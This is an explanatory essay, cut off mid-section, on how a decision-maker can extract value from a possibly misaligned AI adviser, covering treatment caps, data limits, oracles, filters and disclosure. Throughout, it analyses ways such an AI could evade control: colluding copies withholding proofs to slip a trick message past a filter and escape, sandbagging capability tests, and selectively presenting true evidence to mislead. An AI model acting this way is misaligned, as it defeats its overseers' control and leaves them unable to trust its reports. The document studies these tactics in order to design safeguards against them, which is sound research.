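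The first group has no hedge point, because 20% is below one third. In the third group, the hospital treats everyone by default, for a net gain of 65 − 35 = 30. To hedge, it gives the AI a marker that 30 patients have. If none of those 30 would benefit and the AI says so, the hospital treats the other 70 for a net gain of 60. If all 30 would benefit and the AI says they wouldn't, the hospital treats 35 patients whom the treatment helps and 35 whom it harms, for a net gain of 0. In the second group, a hedge can involve only 4 patients.

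| α | Group with 20% | Group with 52% | Group with 65% | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | distrust | distrust | distrust | 34 | 34 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | trust | hedge | hedge | −20 | 88 |
| 0.52 to 0.875 | trust | trust | hedge | −68 | 132 |
| Above 0.875 | trust | trust | trust | −103 | 137 |

(The last two columns count the patients whom the treatment helps minus those whom it harms.)

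As α falls, the hospital first starts hedging in the 65% group, where full trust raises the best case by only 5 but lowers the worst case by 35. It keeps trusting the AI with the 52% group until α is nearly one half. At one half it stops using the AI in every group at once, because from there on each unit of best-case gain comes with one unit of worst-case loss in every group.

Fudenberg and Liang show that this pattern is general. If the hospital's best-case and worst-case payoffs are plotted against each other, the combinations it can't improve on form a chain of straight segments from full distrust to full trust. The chain has a corner for each group whose success rate is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the hospital can reach the points between corners by choosing at random. Along the segment next to full distrust, each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. On each later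 segment the same gain lowers the worst case by more, and the loss is largest for the groups in the middle range whose rates are furthest from one half.

The liar has a second option because the report determines how many patients to treat as well as which ones. From the April 2026 version on, Fudenberg and Liang have the hospital fix the number beforehand and limit how informative the AI's inputs can be, as the next section explains. According to the June version, the hospital never does better by asking for a table than by fixing the number, and it can do worse.

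### Would a misaligned AI keep to the totals?

The model assumes that a misaligned AI never sends a table that doesn't add up. This assumption is safe as long as someone checks the sums, because an AI that sent such a table would do less harm than the misaligned AI in the model. A hospital that caught the error could discard the table and return to its default treatment, and it would also learn that something is wrong with the AI.

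Honest mistakes are more of a problem. An aligned AI that works from data will rarely produce a table that totals exactly 40%, so the hospital has to allow some error. In the example with 19 marked patients, an allowance of just half a percentage point undoes the protection, because a liar can then report that half of the other 81 would benefit, for a total of 40.5%. The worst case falls from −0.19 to −0.39. The hospital can prevent this by scaling every table to exactly 40% before using it. The liar's figure of one half then becomes 49.4%, which is too low for treatment, while an honest table that was slightly off hardly changes.

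### If the known total is wrong

Scaling doesn't help if the 40% is wrong. Suppose the hospital believes that 42% of patients would benefit when only 40% would. The AI can then assign 42 successes in every hundred patients, which is more than enough to get the 81 treated. If the hospital's figure is too low, the danger is smaller. If the hospital believes 35%, a lying AI still can't get the 81 treated, and the main problem is that an honest table will no longer match that figure.

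A hospital's figure for a treatment's success rate is likely to be higher than the rate would be among all patients. Fudenberg and Liang describe the hospital's knowledge as an idealized data set of success rates. But real records cover only patients who received the treatment, and doctors usually chose those patients because they expected it to help.

A hospital that isn't sure of the total can leave a margin. If it is confident only that p is between 0.38 and 0.42, it should hedge as if p were 0.42 and single out fewer than 16% of patients instead of 20%. Each percentage point added to the upper estimate of p lowers the best case by two points. Full trust at p = 0.4 needs no such margin, because the known total wasn't limiting the AI in that case.

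### One weight for bad luck and a bad AI

A lying AI and unfavorable facts are different risks, but the model puts a single weight on both. Take p = 0.25 and a marker that 10 patients in a hundred have. There are four possibilities:

- If the AI is honest and all 10 would benefit, the hospital gains 10.
- If the AI is honest and the marker means nothing, the hospital treats nobody and gains 0.
- If the AI is lying and all 10 would benefit, the most harmful thing it can do is call the marker useless, so the hospital gets 0.
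- If the AI is lying and none of the 10 would benefit, it recommends them and the hospital loses 10.

In an appendix to the September version, Fudenberg and Liang give bad luck a weight of its own, β, for values of p below one third. The hospital's payoff from this marker is then

α × (1 − β) × 10 − (1 − α) × β × 10 = 10 × (α − β)

so it should use the AI only if α is greater than β. The single weight in the main model gives the same answer as setting β to 1 − α. A hospital that becomes more confident in the AI's aims, say by raising α from 0.6 to 0.9, would then also have to become more confident that the marker is useful. Nothing about the AI's aims justifies that. In the June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that they tie the two kinds of uncertainty together, and they leave separating them to future work.

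The cutoff of one half depends heavily on this. A hospital with no idea what the marker means should expect 25% of the patients who have it to benefit, the same as everyone else. The chance that all 10 would benefit can then be at most one in four. Suppose it is exactly that, and that otherwise none of them would. The expected payoff is

α × 0.25 × 10 − (1 − α) × 0.75 × 10

which is positive only if α is above 0.75. If the marker might also mean something in between, α has to be higher still. The hospital can accept a lower α only if its doctors have some reason to think that the marker is a sign of need.

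The known total still helps this hospital a lot. Without it, a misaligned AI could also get the other 90 patients treated, and the hospital should listen to the AI only if α were above about 0.95.

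## Limiting the adviser's information and the number of decisions it can change

In April 2026 Fudenberg and Liang replaced the reporting version of *Friend or Foe*. In the new version, the hospital fixes the share of each group that gets the treatment and limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who would benefit. The AI then picks the patients, and the hospital treats them.

This is closer to delegation than to advice, and having a doctor sign each treatment order may not change that. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is held by whoever controls the information. A doctor who signs whatever the AI proposes has only formal authority.

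### Fixing the number of treatments

Suppose again that the treatment would help 40 of 100 patients. The hospital fixes the number of treatments at 40 and doesn't limit the data. At best, an aligned AI treats the 40 who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a misaligned AI treats 40 of the 60 who would be harmed, for a payoff of −0.4, compared with −0.6 in the reporting version.

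The hedge point also disappears. If the hospital fixes a rate r of up to 40%, its payoff is r in the best case and −r in the worst, so the weighted payoff is r × (2α − 1). The hospital should choose the full 40% if α is above one half and zero if it is below; no intermediate rate does better. At α = 0.6, the full rate is worth 0.08 per patient, compared with 0.04 from hedging, which was the hospital's best option at that α in the reporting version.

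How much a fixed rate helps depends on the group's success rate. If the success rate is below one third, the fixed rate leaves the worst case unchanged, because the known total already kept the AI from getting the larger group treated. If the success rate is 65%, the fixed rate raises the worst case from −0.35 to −0.05, because the AI has to treat 65 of every 100 patients and the treatment would harm only 35.

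A fixed rate doesn't lower the α that the hospital needs, which is still one half in every group. In their June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang therefore caution against relying on treatment rates alone. To do better, the hospital also has to limit the adviser's data.

### Limiting what the data can reveal

In an example from the June version, a treatment would help 8 of 18 patients, and the probability α that the AI is aligned is 3/8. With unlimited data and 8 treatments, the hospital gains 8 if the AI is aligned and loses 8 if it isn't, for an expected loss of 2.

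Now suppose the hospital gives the AI only data that can never show a patient's chance of benefiting to be below one third. At best, such data identify 3 patients who are certain to benefit. Of the other 15, 5 would also benefit, but the data don't show which. The hospital allows 3 treatments. An aligned AI treats the 3 certain cases, for a gain of 3. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat 3 of the other 15, which on average helps one patient and harms two, for a loss of 1. The AI is aligned with probability 3/8, so the hospital's expected payoff is 3 × 3/8 − 1 × 5/8 = 1/2. The hospital now gains from using an AI that is probably misaligned.

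In general, let l and u be the lowest and highest chances of benefiting that the data could reveal for any patient. The chances have to average out to the group's success rate p, so the largest share of patients who can have the highest chance is

r = (p − l) ÷ (u − l)

and the hospital fixes the treatment rate at r. For p below one half, the best choice is u = 1, with

l = 1 − √[(1 − p) ÷ (2(1 − α))]

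or zero if this is negative. Fudenberg and Liang gave this formula in September 2025 for success rates up to one third. The June version proves it for every rate below one half and adds a mirror image for rates above.

If p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the lower limit is 1 − √0.7, or about 0.163. The treatment rate is the same, but only because α is one half. Of 1,000 patients, 300 would benefit. At best, the data identify 163 of them with certainty and leave the other 837 patients each with a 16.3% chance of benefiting. An aligned AI treats the 163, for a gain of 163. A misaligned AI treats 163 of the others, helping about 27 and harming about 137, for a net loss of 110. The weighted payoff is about 27, compared with zero if the data were unlimited.

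| α | Lowest chance the data may reveal | Patients treated per 1,000 | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 300 | 300 | −300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 252 | 252 | −219 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 163 | 163 | −110 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 23.6% | 83 | 83 | −44 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 29.3% | 10 | 10 | −4 | 0.1 |

The hospital benefits from relying on the AI to some extent as long as α is above about 0.29, although the benefit is almost zero near that value. The hospital doesn't need to limit the data when α is 0.65 or higher.

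These cutoffs can be below one half because the number of treatments is fixed. The earlier result, that an adviser can't help a receiver who has two actions and no private information if α is below one half, didn't fix the number of times each action is taken. Without a fixed number, a misaligned AI with the same data could have all 837 of the other patients treated, for a net loss of 563, and α would have to be above 0.78 for the advice to help. The buyer with one painting can't use this protection, because the rate for a single decision can only be zero or one, and either leaves the AI nothing to choose.

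### Why the limits should be one-sided

The best data in these examples can prove that the treatment will help a patient but can't prove that it will harm one. The data could, for example, show whether a patient has a marker that occurs only in patients who would benefit, but not in all of them. A patient with the marker would certainly benefit, and one without it still might.

Adding an upper limit to the data makes both the best and worst cases worse. Suppose the hospital in the p = 0.3 example keeps the lower limit of 16.3% and adds an upper limit of 83.7%. The largest share of patients who can have the highest chance rises to 20.3%. If the hospital treats that many, it gains 137 per thousand in the best case and loses 137 in the worst, so the AI is worthless again at α = 0.5. Without the upper limit, the data can show conclusively that a patient will benefit, so an aligned AI achieves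 more with fewer treatments and a misaligned AI has fewer treatments to misuse.

The lower limit keeps a misaligned AI from finding the patients whom the treatment is sure to harm, but it also hides 137 of the 300 patients who would benefit. The hospital therefore relaxes the limit as α rises.

The arrangement reverses when the success rate is above one half. If the treatment would help 70% of patients, for example, the hospital treats everyone by default and the AI chooses which patients not to treat. The data may then prove that the treatment would harm a patient, but at α = 0.5 they should never show that a patient's chance of being harmed is below 16.3%.

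### Which groups to hand over first

As α rises from zero, the hospital should first hand over the groups with success rates nearest one half. The lower limit on the data can't be higher than the group's average, so at best it makes a misaligned AI pick patients who are no worse than average. In a group with a 44% success rate, treating a hundred average patients helps 44 and harms 56, a net loss of 12. In a group with a 10% rate, the net loss is 80. An aligned AI gains up to 100 from a hundred treatments in either group.

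Comparing the gain with this smallest possible loss gives the lowest α at which the AI is any use in a group with p below one half:

(½ − p) ÷ (1 − p)

For p above one half, 1 − p takes the place of p. The June version's example has three age groups, with success rates of 4/9, 70% and 10%.

| Age group | Success rate | AI has a role if α is above | Data need no limit from α = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
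| 40–75 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The hospital hands over the youngest group first but limits the data for that group longest, because limits work well there. Limits do little for the oldest group, where the hospital goes from no reliance to full reliance between 0.44 and 0.55.

Giving more weight to harm raises these cutoffs a lot. If the hospital treats only when the chance of benefit is above some threshold t, then t replaces the ½ in the formula for groups with p below both t and ½. When harming a patient is four times as bad as helping one is good, t is 0.8, and a group with a success rate of 30% needs α above 0.71 instead of 0.29.

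### Which totals anyone can check

Both limits are useful only if someone can enforce them. A limit on treatment rates is easier to enforce, because a hospital can count its treatments without knowing whether any of them was right. Fudenberg and Liang point to US employment guidelines from 1978 and fair-lending procedures from 2009, which use selection, approval and denial rates by group as indicators for further review. This use of rates is weaker than Fudenberg and Liang's, because a rate that triggers a review doesn't prevent any decisions beforehand.

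The count has to come from records that the AI doesn't control. If the AI also recorded which group each patient belonged to, it could move patients into a group that still had treatments left. The model also assumes that the AI chooses among all the patients at once. Real patients arrive over months, so even an aligned AI may use up the year's treatments before the neediest patients appear. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies this kind of control over time, where an AI's current reports and actions can change the limits it faces later.

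Unlike checking a report against a known total, fixing the treatment rate still limits the harm when the hospital is wrong about the success rate. Suppose the hospital fixes treatment at 40% but only 30% of patients would benefit. A misaligned AI still can't harm more than 40 in every 100 patients. The mistake mostly reduces the benefit from an aligned AI, which has to treat 10 patients it knows the treatment will harm, so the net gain falls from 30 to 20.

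### How much an input reveals to a more capable system

Limits on informativeness are much harder to verify, because the hospital has to know what a system more capable than its own experts could find in the data. Medical images can contain information that experts don't expect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally thought impossible. On chest x-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They still did better than chance when the researchers shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels. Nobody had put this information into the x-rays on purpose, and the researchers couldn't find a particular feature that explained the models' accuracy.

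Removing such information is also difficult. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained models to diagnose disease and then measured how well race could be predicted from what the models had learned. On x-rays from another source, cropping the images to the lungs lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.593. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered it to 0.566 but also made the diagnoses worse. On x-rays from the original source, neither method made much difference. These scores cover only what the models picked up while learning to diagnose disease, so a system that was looking for information about race might find more.

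Tests with older methods can also badly understate what a newer system will find in the same data. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous forum accounts to their owners' professional profiles. When the methods were set so that 99% of proposed matches were right, an older method found 0.1% of the owners and a method using language models found 45.1%. The clues the models used had always been in the text, and a skilled investigator would also recognize them, but using them on a large scale had cost too much. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that what an observer can learn from data depends on its computing power, which standard measures of information ignore.

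The hospital could test how much the AI itself can infer from an input, but a misaligned AI may deliberately underperform. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that a system can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more. If so, the test gives only a lower bound on what the AI can infer, and the hospital needs an upper bound.

For very simple data, the hospital can find the limit by counting. If the only input is a yes-or-no marker, no system can learn more from it than the success rates among patients with and without it. But a hospital that has measured those rates can choose the patients itself and hardly needs the AI. The AI is useful when the hospital knows how much the data could reveal but doesn't know how to interpret them.

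Adding noise to the data limits the harm a misaligned AI can do, however capable it is, but also limits how much an aligned AI can help. Suppose that p is 0.3 and the hospital secretly replaces each patient's data, with probability 0.54, with those of a random patient from the same group. No system can then tell that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 16.3% or above 62%. At the best treatment rate, the hospital gains 71 per thousand if the AI is aligned and loses 202 if it is misaligned, so it gains on average only if α is above 0.74. The hospital would do better to fix the treatment rate and leave the data unchanged.

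The remaining option is to rely on expert judgment about what a particular kind of data could show. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that some patterns of irregular heartbeat might be strong evidence that a patient needs a certain heart procedure, while no pattern could be decisive evidence against it. A cardiologist may be right about this, but radiologists were just as confident about what x-rays could show, and they were wrong.

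If the judgment is wrong, the fixed rate still limits the damage. In the example with α = 0.5, if the data are decisive about harm, a misaligned AI can harm all 163 patients it treats. The net loss is then 163 instead of 110, and the hospital's weighted payoff falls from 27 to zero. At α = 0.4, the expected gain of 7 becomes an expected loss of 17. A hospital that doubts its limits on the data should therefore rely on the AI only if α is above one half, the same threshold that applies when it fixes only the rate.

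### What an aligned AI can no longer do

At α = 0.5 and p = 0.3, an aligned AI can treat at most 163 of the 300 patients who would benefit. It may be able to identify the others from a scan that the hospital has withheld.

The AI also has to use every treatment the hospital has allotted. If the data are useless, an aligned AI in the reporting version can say so, and the hospital treats nobody. In the revised model it must still treat 163 patients, and it will help about 49 and harm 114. The hospital can avoid this by setting a maximum treatment rate instead of a fixed one. For groups that the hospital wouldn't treat by default, this leaves the best and worst cases in the table unchanged, because a misaligned AI does the most harm by using every treatment anyway. The maximum helps when the hospital isn't sure that the data are informative. Suppose they are either as informative as the limits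 allow or completely useless. At α = 0.5, the hospital should go ahead with a fixed rate only if the chance that they are informative is above 71%, but with a maximum the threshold falls to 55%.

Strict delegation also ignores what the doctors know. At α = 0.5, a patient the AI picks has a 58% chance of benefiting, which is the average of 100% from an aligned AI and 16.3% from a misaligned one. If a doctor whose independent judgment is right four times in five thinks the treatment would harm that patient, the chance falls to 26%, and the hospital should leave the patient out. If doctors can strike names off the AI's list, the list becomes advice again, but the AI still can't add names to it.

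## Short answers, filtered answers and reports that can be checked

A buyer considering one painting can't use a cap, as a hospital can with treatments, but can still restrict the adviser's message. The buyer can allow only a few possible answers, put a filter between themselves and the adviser, or ask for evidence that some advisers couldn't produce, or could produce only by giving something up.

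### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, an AI that only answers questions and must pick each answer from a fixed list. They make the worst-case assumption that an AI free to write any message would find and send one that gets its users to release it from confinement. The operators therefore need a list that leaves such messages out. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For questions with more possible answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter answers.

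Limiting the adviser to a short list of answers stops it from adding anything else, such as flattery, a threat or the offer of a deal. When trust is low, the buyer loses very little from this restriction. In the trust region example, the adviser's belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the adviser can say only whether the painting is more likely genuine or fake. When the answer is "genuine", an aligned adviser's belief averages 0.75 and an adversarial one's 0.25. At α = 0.8 the best bid is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, or $650,000. The worst-case squared error is then 0.2275, compared with 0.225 for exact probabilities with a trust region and 0.250 for no adviser, so the one-word answer keeps about 91% of the benefit. At α = 0.99 it keeps only 77%, because a buyer with that much trust could have used most of the detail in an exact probability.

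Short answers can add up to a long one, though. Suppose the operators consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the operators can check the first half of the answer before they run the second oracle. But if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could also build up a dangerous message over a series of questions, so it must care only about the reward for its next answer.

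An answer can also change the facts it describes. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6, a forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Now and then the system hides an answer from everyone and automatically scores it against what happens, and the oracle earns rewards only for these hidden answers. It therefore forecasts 6, the profit if nobody reads the forecast, even though the company will earn 7.8 if people do read it.

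### The worst item on the list

Both designs rely on the oracle wanting its reward once it can't escape. An adversarial adviser wants the buyer to lose, and limiting it to a list of answers doesn't stop it from choosing the most harmful one.

Suppose the buyer asks the AI which of eight lots to buy. The best would earn $40,000, the worst would lose $30,000, and the average gain is $5,000. If α is the probability that the AI is aligned, the expected gain from following its advice is at least 40α − 30(1 − α) thousand dollars. This lower bound exceeds the expected gain from picking a lot at random only if α is above one half.

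The buyer doesn't know which lot is worst, but can leave every lot that costs more than $10,000 off the list, so that a bad answer loses at most $10,000. If the best remaining lot earns $25,000 and the average is still $5,000, advice about the cheaper lots is worth having once α is above 0.43. When α is above 0.57, the full list is better, because the expensive bargains are then worth the risk. So the buyer should choose the list based on how much harm each answer could do, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

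### A filter that passes on one bit

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) asks whether people could get useful work from an AI that is far more capable than they are and wants to destroy civilization. In this thought experiment, the AI can communicate only through a filter that its owner can program. The owner can destroy the AI or release it into another world, from which it can't affect this one. The AI wants this release more than anything else, including the end of civilization. The owner can also create as many such AIs as needed.

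In Christiano's example, the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. A program can check whether a proof is valid. But a theorem has many valid proofs, so if the filter let any valid proof through, the AI could pick one whose text also encodes a threat or a trick. Christiano therefore has the filter hold back the proof and report only whether it is valid. The report always comes after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't signal through its timing. The owner releases the AI if the proof is valid and destroys it otherwise.

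The owner can work out the proof from a series of such reports, though not from a single one. The owner puts each question to a new AI. The first must find a proof one symbol long, the next a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then finds the symbols in order, first asking whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if not, whether there is one that begins with 1.

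Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 0110, 1001 and 1011. The owner learns that some proof begins with 0 but none begins with 00, so the second symbol is 1. The owner then learns that none begins with 010, so the third is also 1, and the last answer shows that 0110 is valid. The owner gets the first proof in numerical order, even if every AI would rather have sent 1011.

An AI can't fake a "yes", because the filter accepts only valid proofs. It can deceive the owner only by withholding a proof, and then the owner destroys the AI. If that threat works, the AIs have no influence over which proof comes out.

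Christiano also describes a method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. About 40 questions find the length by repeatedly halving the range. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs, and about 40 more questions find how many conditions leave a single valid proof. If there were a thousand valid proofs, about ten conditions would be enough. The filter can then let the proof itself through, because the AI has no other valid message to send.

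### When the AIs cooperate

The scheme fails if some AIs are willing to sacrifice themselves for the others. Suppose 1011 is the proof that contains a trick. The AI that must find a proof beginning with 0 withholds 0110, and the one that must find a proof beginning with 100 withholds 1001. The owner then gets 1011, and the AIs have given up only two releases.

The AIs don't need to communicate to do this. As commenters on the post pointed out, each can work out that the others are in a similar position and will reason similarly. An AI that escapes thanks to the trick could then pursue a compromise among all their aims.

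Christiano replied that a later AI cannot compensate one that cares most about its own release. But this argument depends on the owner reliably giving the AI that aim. Even then, Christiano conceded, nobody could prove how a rational AI would act. It might, for example, suspect that it was in a simulation. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and wrote in a comment that the problem was too loosely stated to make sense.

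The objection does not rule out using the filter only for questions with a unique answer, such as the prime factors of a number, as one commenter suggested. If the checker has no bugs and the filter sets the format and timing, the AIs can still refuse to answer, but they cannot choose between answers, however well they coordinate.

### Evidence and unravelling

The buyer may be able to check the evidence for "it's genuine", even though no program can check the claim itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied sellers who can't lie but can be vague or say nothing. In one example, a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller knows how many it contains. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price.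 If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

Suppose a painting is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1 million, and an adviser that wants the highest possible bid can prove its value. If advisers never offered proof, the buyer would bid $500,000, so advisers with paintings worth more than that would start to offer it. The buyer would then infer that any painting without proof was worth less than $500,000 and bid $250,000. Advisers with paintings worth more than $250,000 would then offer proof too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It leads an adviser that could tell the buyer nothing through cheap talk to reveal everything, and the buyer doesn't need to know α.

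Unravelling is complete only if the buyer knows what the adviser wants. In the earlier auction, where half the paintings are genuine, suppose the adviser can always prove whether a painting is genuine. If misaligned advisers always want the buyer to bid, they prove it whenever a painting is genuine, so silence means a fake and the buyer is always right. If they are adversarial, they stay silent about every painting. At α = 0.7, the buyer then gets proof 70% of the time and guesses otherwise, so 85% of decisions are right, compared with 70% under cheap talk. At α = 0.4, the figures are 70% and 50%. Conclusive proof is useful at any α above zero, because a misaligned adviser can withhold it but can't use it to mislead the buyer.

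### When the adviser may know nothing

Unravelling also weakens if silence has an innocent explanation. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, investors in Dye's model can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

Let p be the chance that the adviser doesn't know what the painting is worth. An adviser that does know offers proof only if the value is above some threshold T. At T, the proven value equals the bid that follows silence. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's general condition reduces to

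T = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If p is 0.25, T is one third. The buyer bids $333,000 after silence, and the adviser hides every value below that. Even if p is only 0.01, the adviser can hide the worst 9% of paintings. "I can't tell" is often a believable answer from an AI, so p will rarely be close to zero.

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) points out that bad news from another source can lead to the disclosure of hidden information. Suppose p is 0.25, and the adviser knows that the painting is worth $200,000 but has said nothing. If the buyer then learns elsewhere that the value is below $300,000, the bid falls to $100,000 unless the adviser speaks. The adviser now proves that the painting is worth $200,000, which also shows that it had been hiding something.

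The cost of proof has a similar effect. If proving a painting's value costs the adviser $50,000, it won't do so for paintings worth less than $100,000. The buyer bids $50,000 for these, which is their average value.

### Valid reports and complete reports

A report is *valid* if everything in it is true and *complete* if it leaves out nothing relevant. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a salesman with verifiable data reveals everything that matters to the buyer, but notes that this holds only if the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Verifying that claim is usually much harder than verifying the data.

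Milgrom also considers a buyer who can review only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable items. Suppose there are ten quality scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer has time for three. The best three average about 82, compared with 50 for all ten. A buyer who knows there are ten can correct for this. If the third-best score is 73, the seven unreported scores are below it and average about 36, which brings the buyer's estimate of the overall average back to about 50.

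This correction requires knowing which way the adviser selects. Suppose the adviser knows whether a painting is genuine and also has several independent test results, each right 80% of the time. It must show the buyer one real result but can choose which, and the buyer follows it. An adversarial adviser shows a wrong result whenever it has one.

| Test results | Right if the adviser is aligned | Right if it is adversarial | Right at α = 0.7 | Right if the buyer sees every result |
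|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 51% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 11% | 73% | 98% |

When the adviser can choose which of ten results to show, valid evidence is barely better than cheap talk, which leaves the buyer right 70% of the time. The more information an adversarial adviser has, the more likely it is to have a true fact that misleads. A buyer who sees all ten results is right 98% of the time, whether the adviser is aligned or misaligned, so it helps if someone else, such as the laboratory, can confirm how many tests there were.

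### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

In their theory of incentives for honesty, Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide an ability but not fake one. In their model, an AI's type includes its aims, the actions it can take and the information it can get. One type can pass for another only if it can do everything the other can do and get information that is at least as good.

They prove a *revelation principle* for such AIs. If an owner can achieve an outcome with some scheme of messages and rewards, the owner can also achieve it by asking the AI for its type, recommending an action, and setting rewards that make honesty and obedience the AI's best choice. Because the AI acts after it reports, the rewards must also deter it from lying and then disobeying, for example by understating its abilities and then ignoring the recommendation.

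One of their examples has the same payoffs as the earlier example of the biased adviser, but the AI acts instead of advising. In auction terms, the AI places the bids, and it wants to bid a fixed amount above each painting's value. The buyer can only set a limit on the bids. If the fixed amount is $300,000, the best limit is $700,000. The AI then bids $700,000 for every painting worth $400,000 or more, and those paintings are worth $700,000 on average.

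Suppose there are two equally likely AIs. The weaker can bid up to $800,000 and adds $300,000, while the stronger can bid up to $1 million and adds $220,000. The best limits are $700,000 for the weaker and $780,000 for the stronger. A test of ability distinguishes them, because the weaker can't pass it and the stronger has no reason to fail.

Now suppose the stronger AI is the one that adds $300,000. The buyer would like to limit it to $700,000 and allow the weaker one $780,000, but then the stronger AI would fail the test on purpose to get the higher limit. The AIs will report their ability honestly only if the limit never falls as proven ability rises. The buyer's best option is therefore to set the same limit for both, about $737,000, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues show that this result holds generally when more capable AIs are more biased. A safety policy that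 gives an AI less freedom after a high score creates the same reason to underperform.

An AI's aims are harder to establish than its abilities, because it can demonstrate a skill but not a lack of bias. In another of their examples, every AI can claim any bias, so the buyer again has to set a single limit on bids. If α is 0.6 and misaligned AIs add $300,000, the best limit is about $810,000, which also stops an aligned AI from bidding the full value of the most valuable paintings.

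Rewards can do more if the owner later learns the truth. Bergemann and colleagues note that a reward based on how well the AI's report matches the true state can get the AI to reveal everything it believes about that state, though not its aims or abilities. This assumes the owner can make the reward large enough to outweigh whatever the AI would gain by lying.

### When deception has a cost

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, assume that the sender can lie but that deceiving the receiver lowers its payoff. The loss grows with the gap between the receiver's resulting belief and the belief an expected message would have produced, so a lie that nobody believes causes no loss. An AI might face such a loss because training made it averse to deception, or because someone later checks its reports and penalizes it.

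Let k be the cost per unit of distance. The biased adviser wants bids b above the value. If the buyer believes its report, exaggerating by a small amount d gains the adviser 2bd − d² and costs it kd. The adviser therefore tells the exact truth if k is at least 2b. Eilat and Neeman show that when k is smaller, the adviser's best equilibrium is the one that cheap talk would give with a bias of b − k/2. At b = 0.12, a cost of k = 0.16 reduces the effective bias to 0.04. The adviser can then use four intervals instead of two, and the buyer's average squared error falls from 0.035 to 0.013.

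If the adviser pushes one action, a higher cost can leave the buyer worse off. Suppose one painting in three at an auction is genuine and the adviser gains 1 from any bid. A buyer who never bids is right 67% of the time. If the cost k is below 1, advice can't raise that rate. At k = 1, claiming that a fake is certainly genuine costs the adviser exactly what it gains from the bid, so the adviser can credibly tell the truth and the buyer is always right.

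As k rises further, people can rely on the adviser to follow less informative rules, which it prefers. At k = 1.5, it can say "yes" to every genuine painting and a quarter of the fakes, so a "yes" is right two times in three. The buyer still bids on "yes", but decides correctly only 83% of the time. At k = 2, the adviser says "yes" to half the fakes, and the buyer is back to 67%. The buyer would do best if k were only just high enough for the adviser to be honest, much as the firm gained from mistrusting the central bank.

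A penalty for lying deters an adversarial adviser only if it exceeds what the harm is worth to the adviser. If the adviser values a wrong decision at 3, a penalty of 1 won't make it honest. A buyer who doesn't know how much the adviser wants to do harm has to estimate the chance that the penalty is high enough, which is no easier than estimating α.

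## Learning the sender's type from its record and from tests

A buyer who has used the same adviser before can check its old reports. If aligned advisers always tell the truth, each true report multiplies the odds of alignment by 1/q, where q is the chance that a misaligned adviser would have told the truth on that occasion. If misaligned advisers lie half the time, five true reports in a row raise α from 0.6 to 0.98. But if misaligned advisers are telling the truth for the time being, q is 1, and even a thousand true reports leave α at 0.6.

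### Truth now, one lie later

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a sender who is either a friend or an enemy and repeatedly advises the same receiver. The receiver learns after each decision whether the report was true, and some decisions matter more than others.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the buyer will attend two auctions with the same adviser. In the first, a right decision earns $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000. In the second, the amounts are $10,000. Each painting is as likely to be genuine as fake, and the adviser knows which it is.

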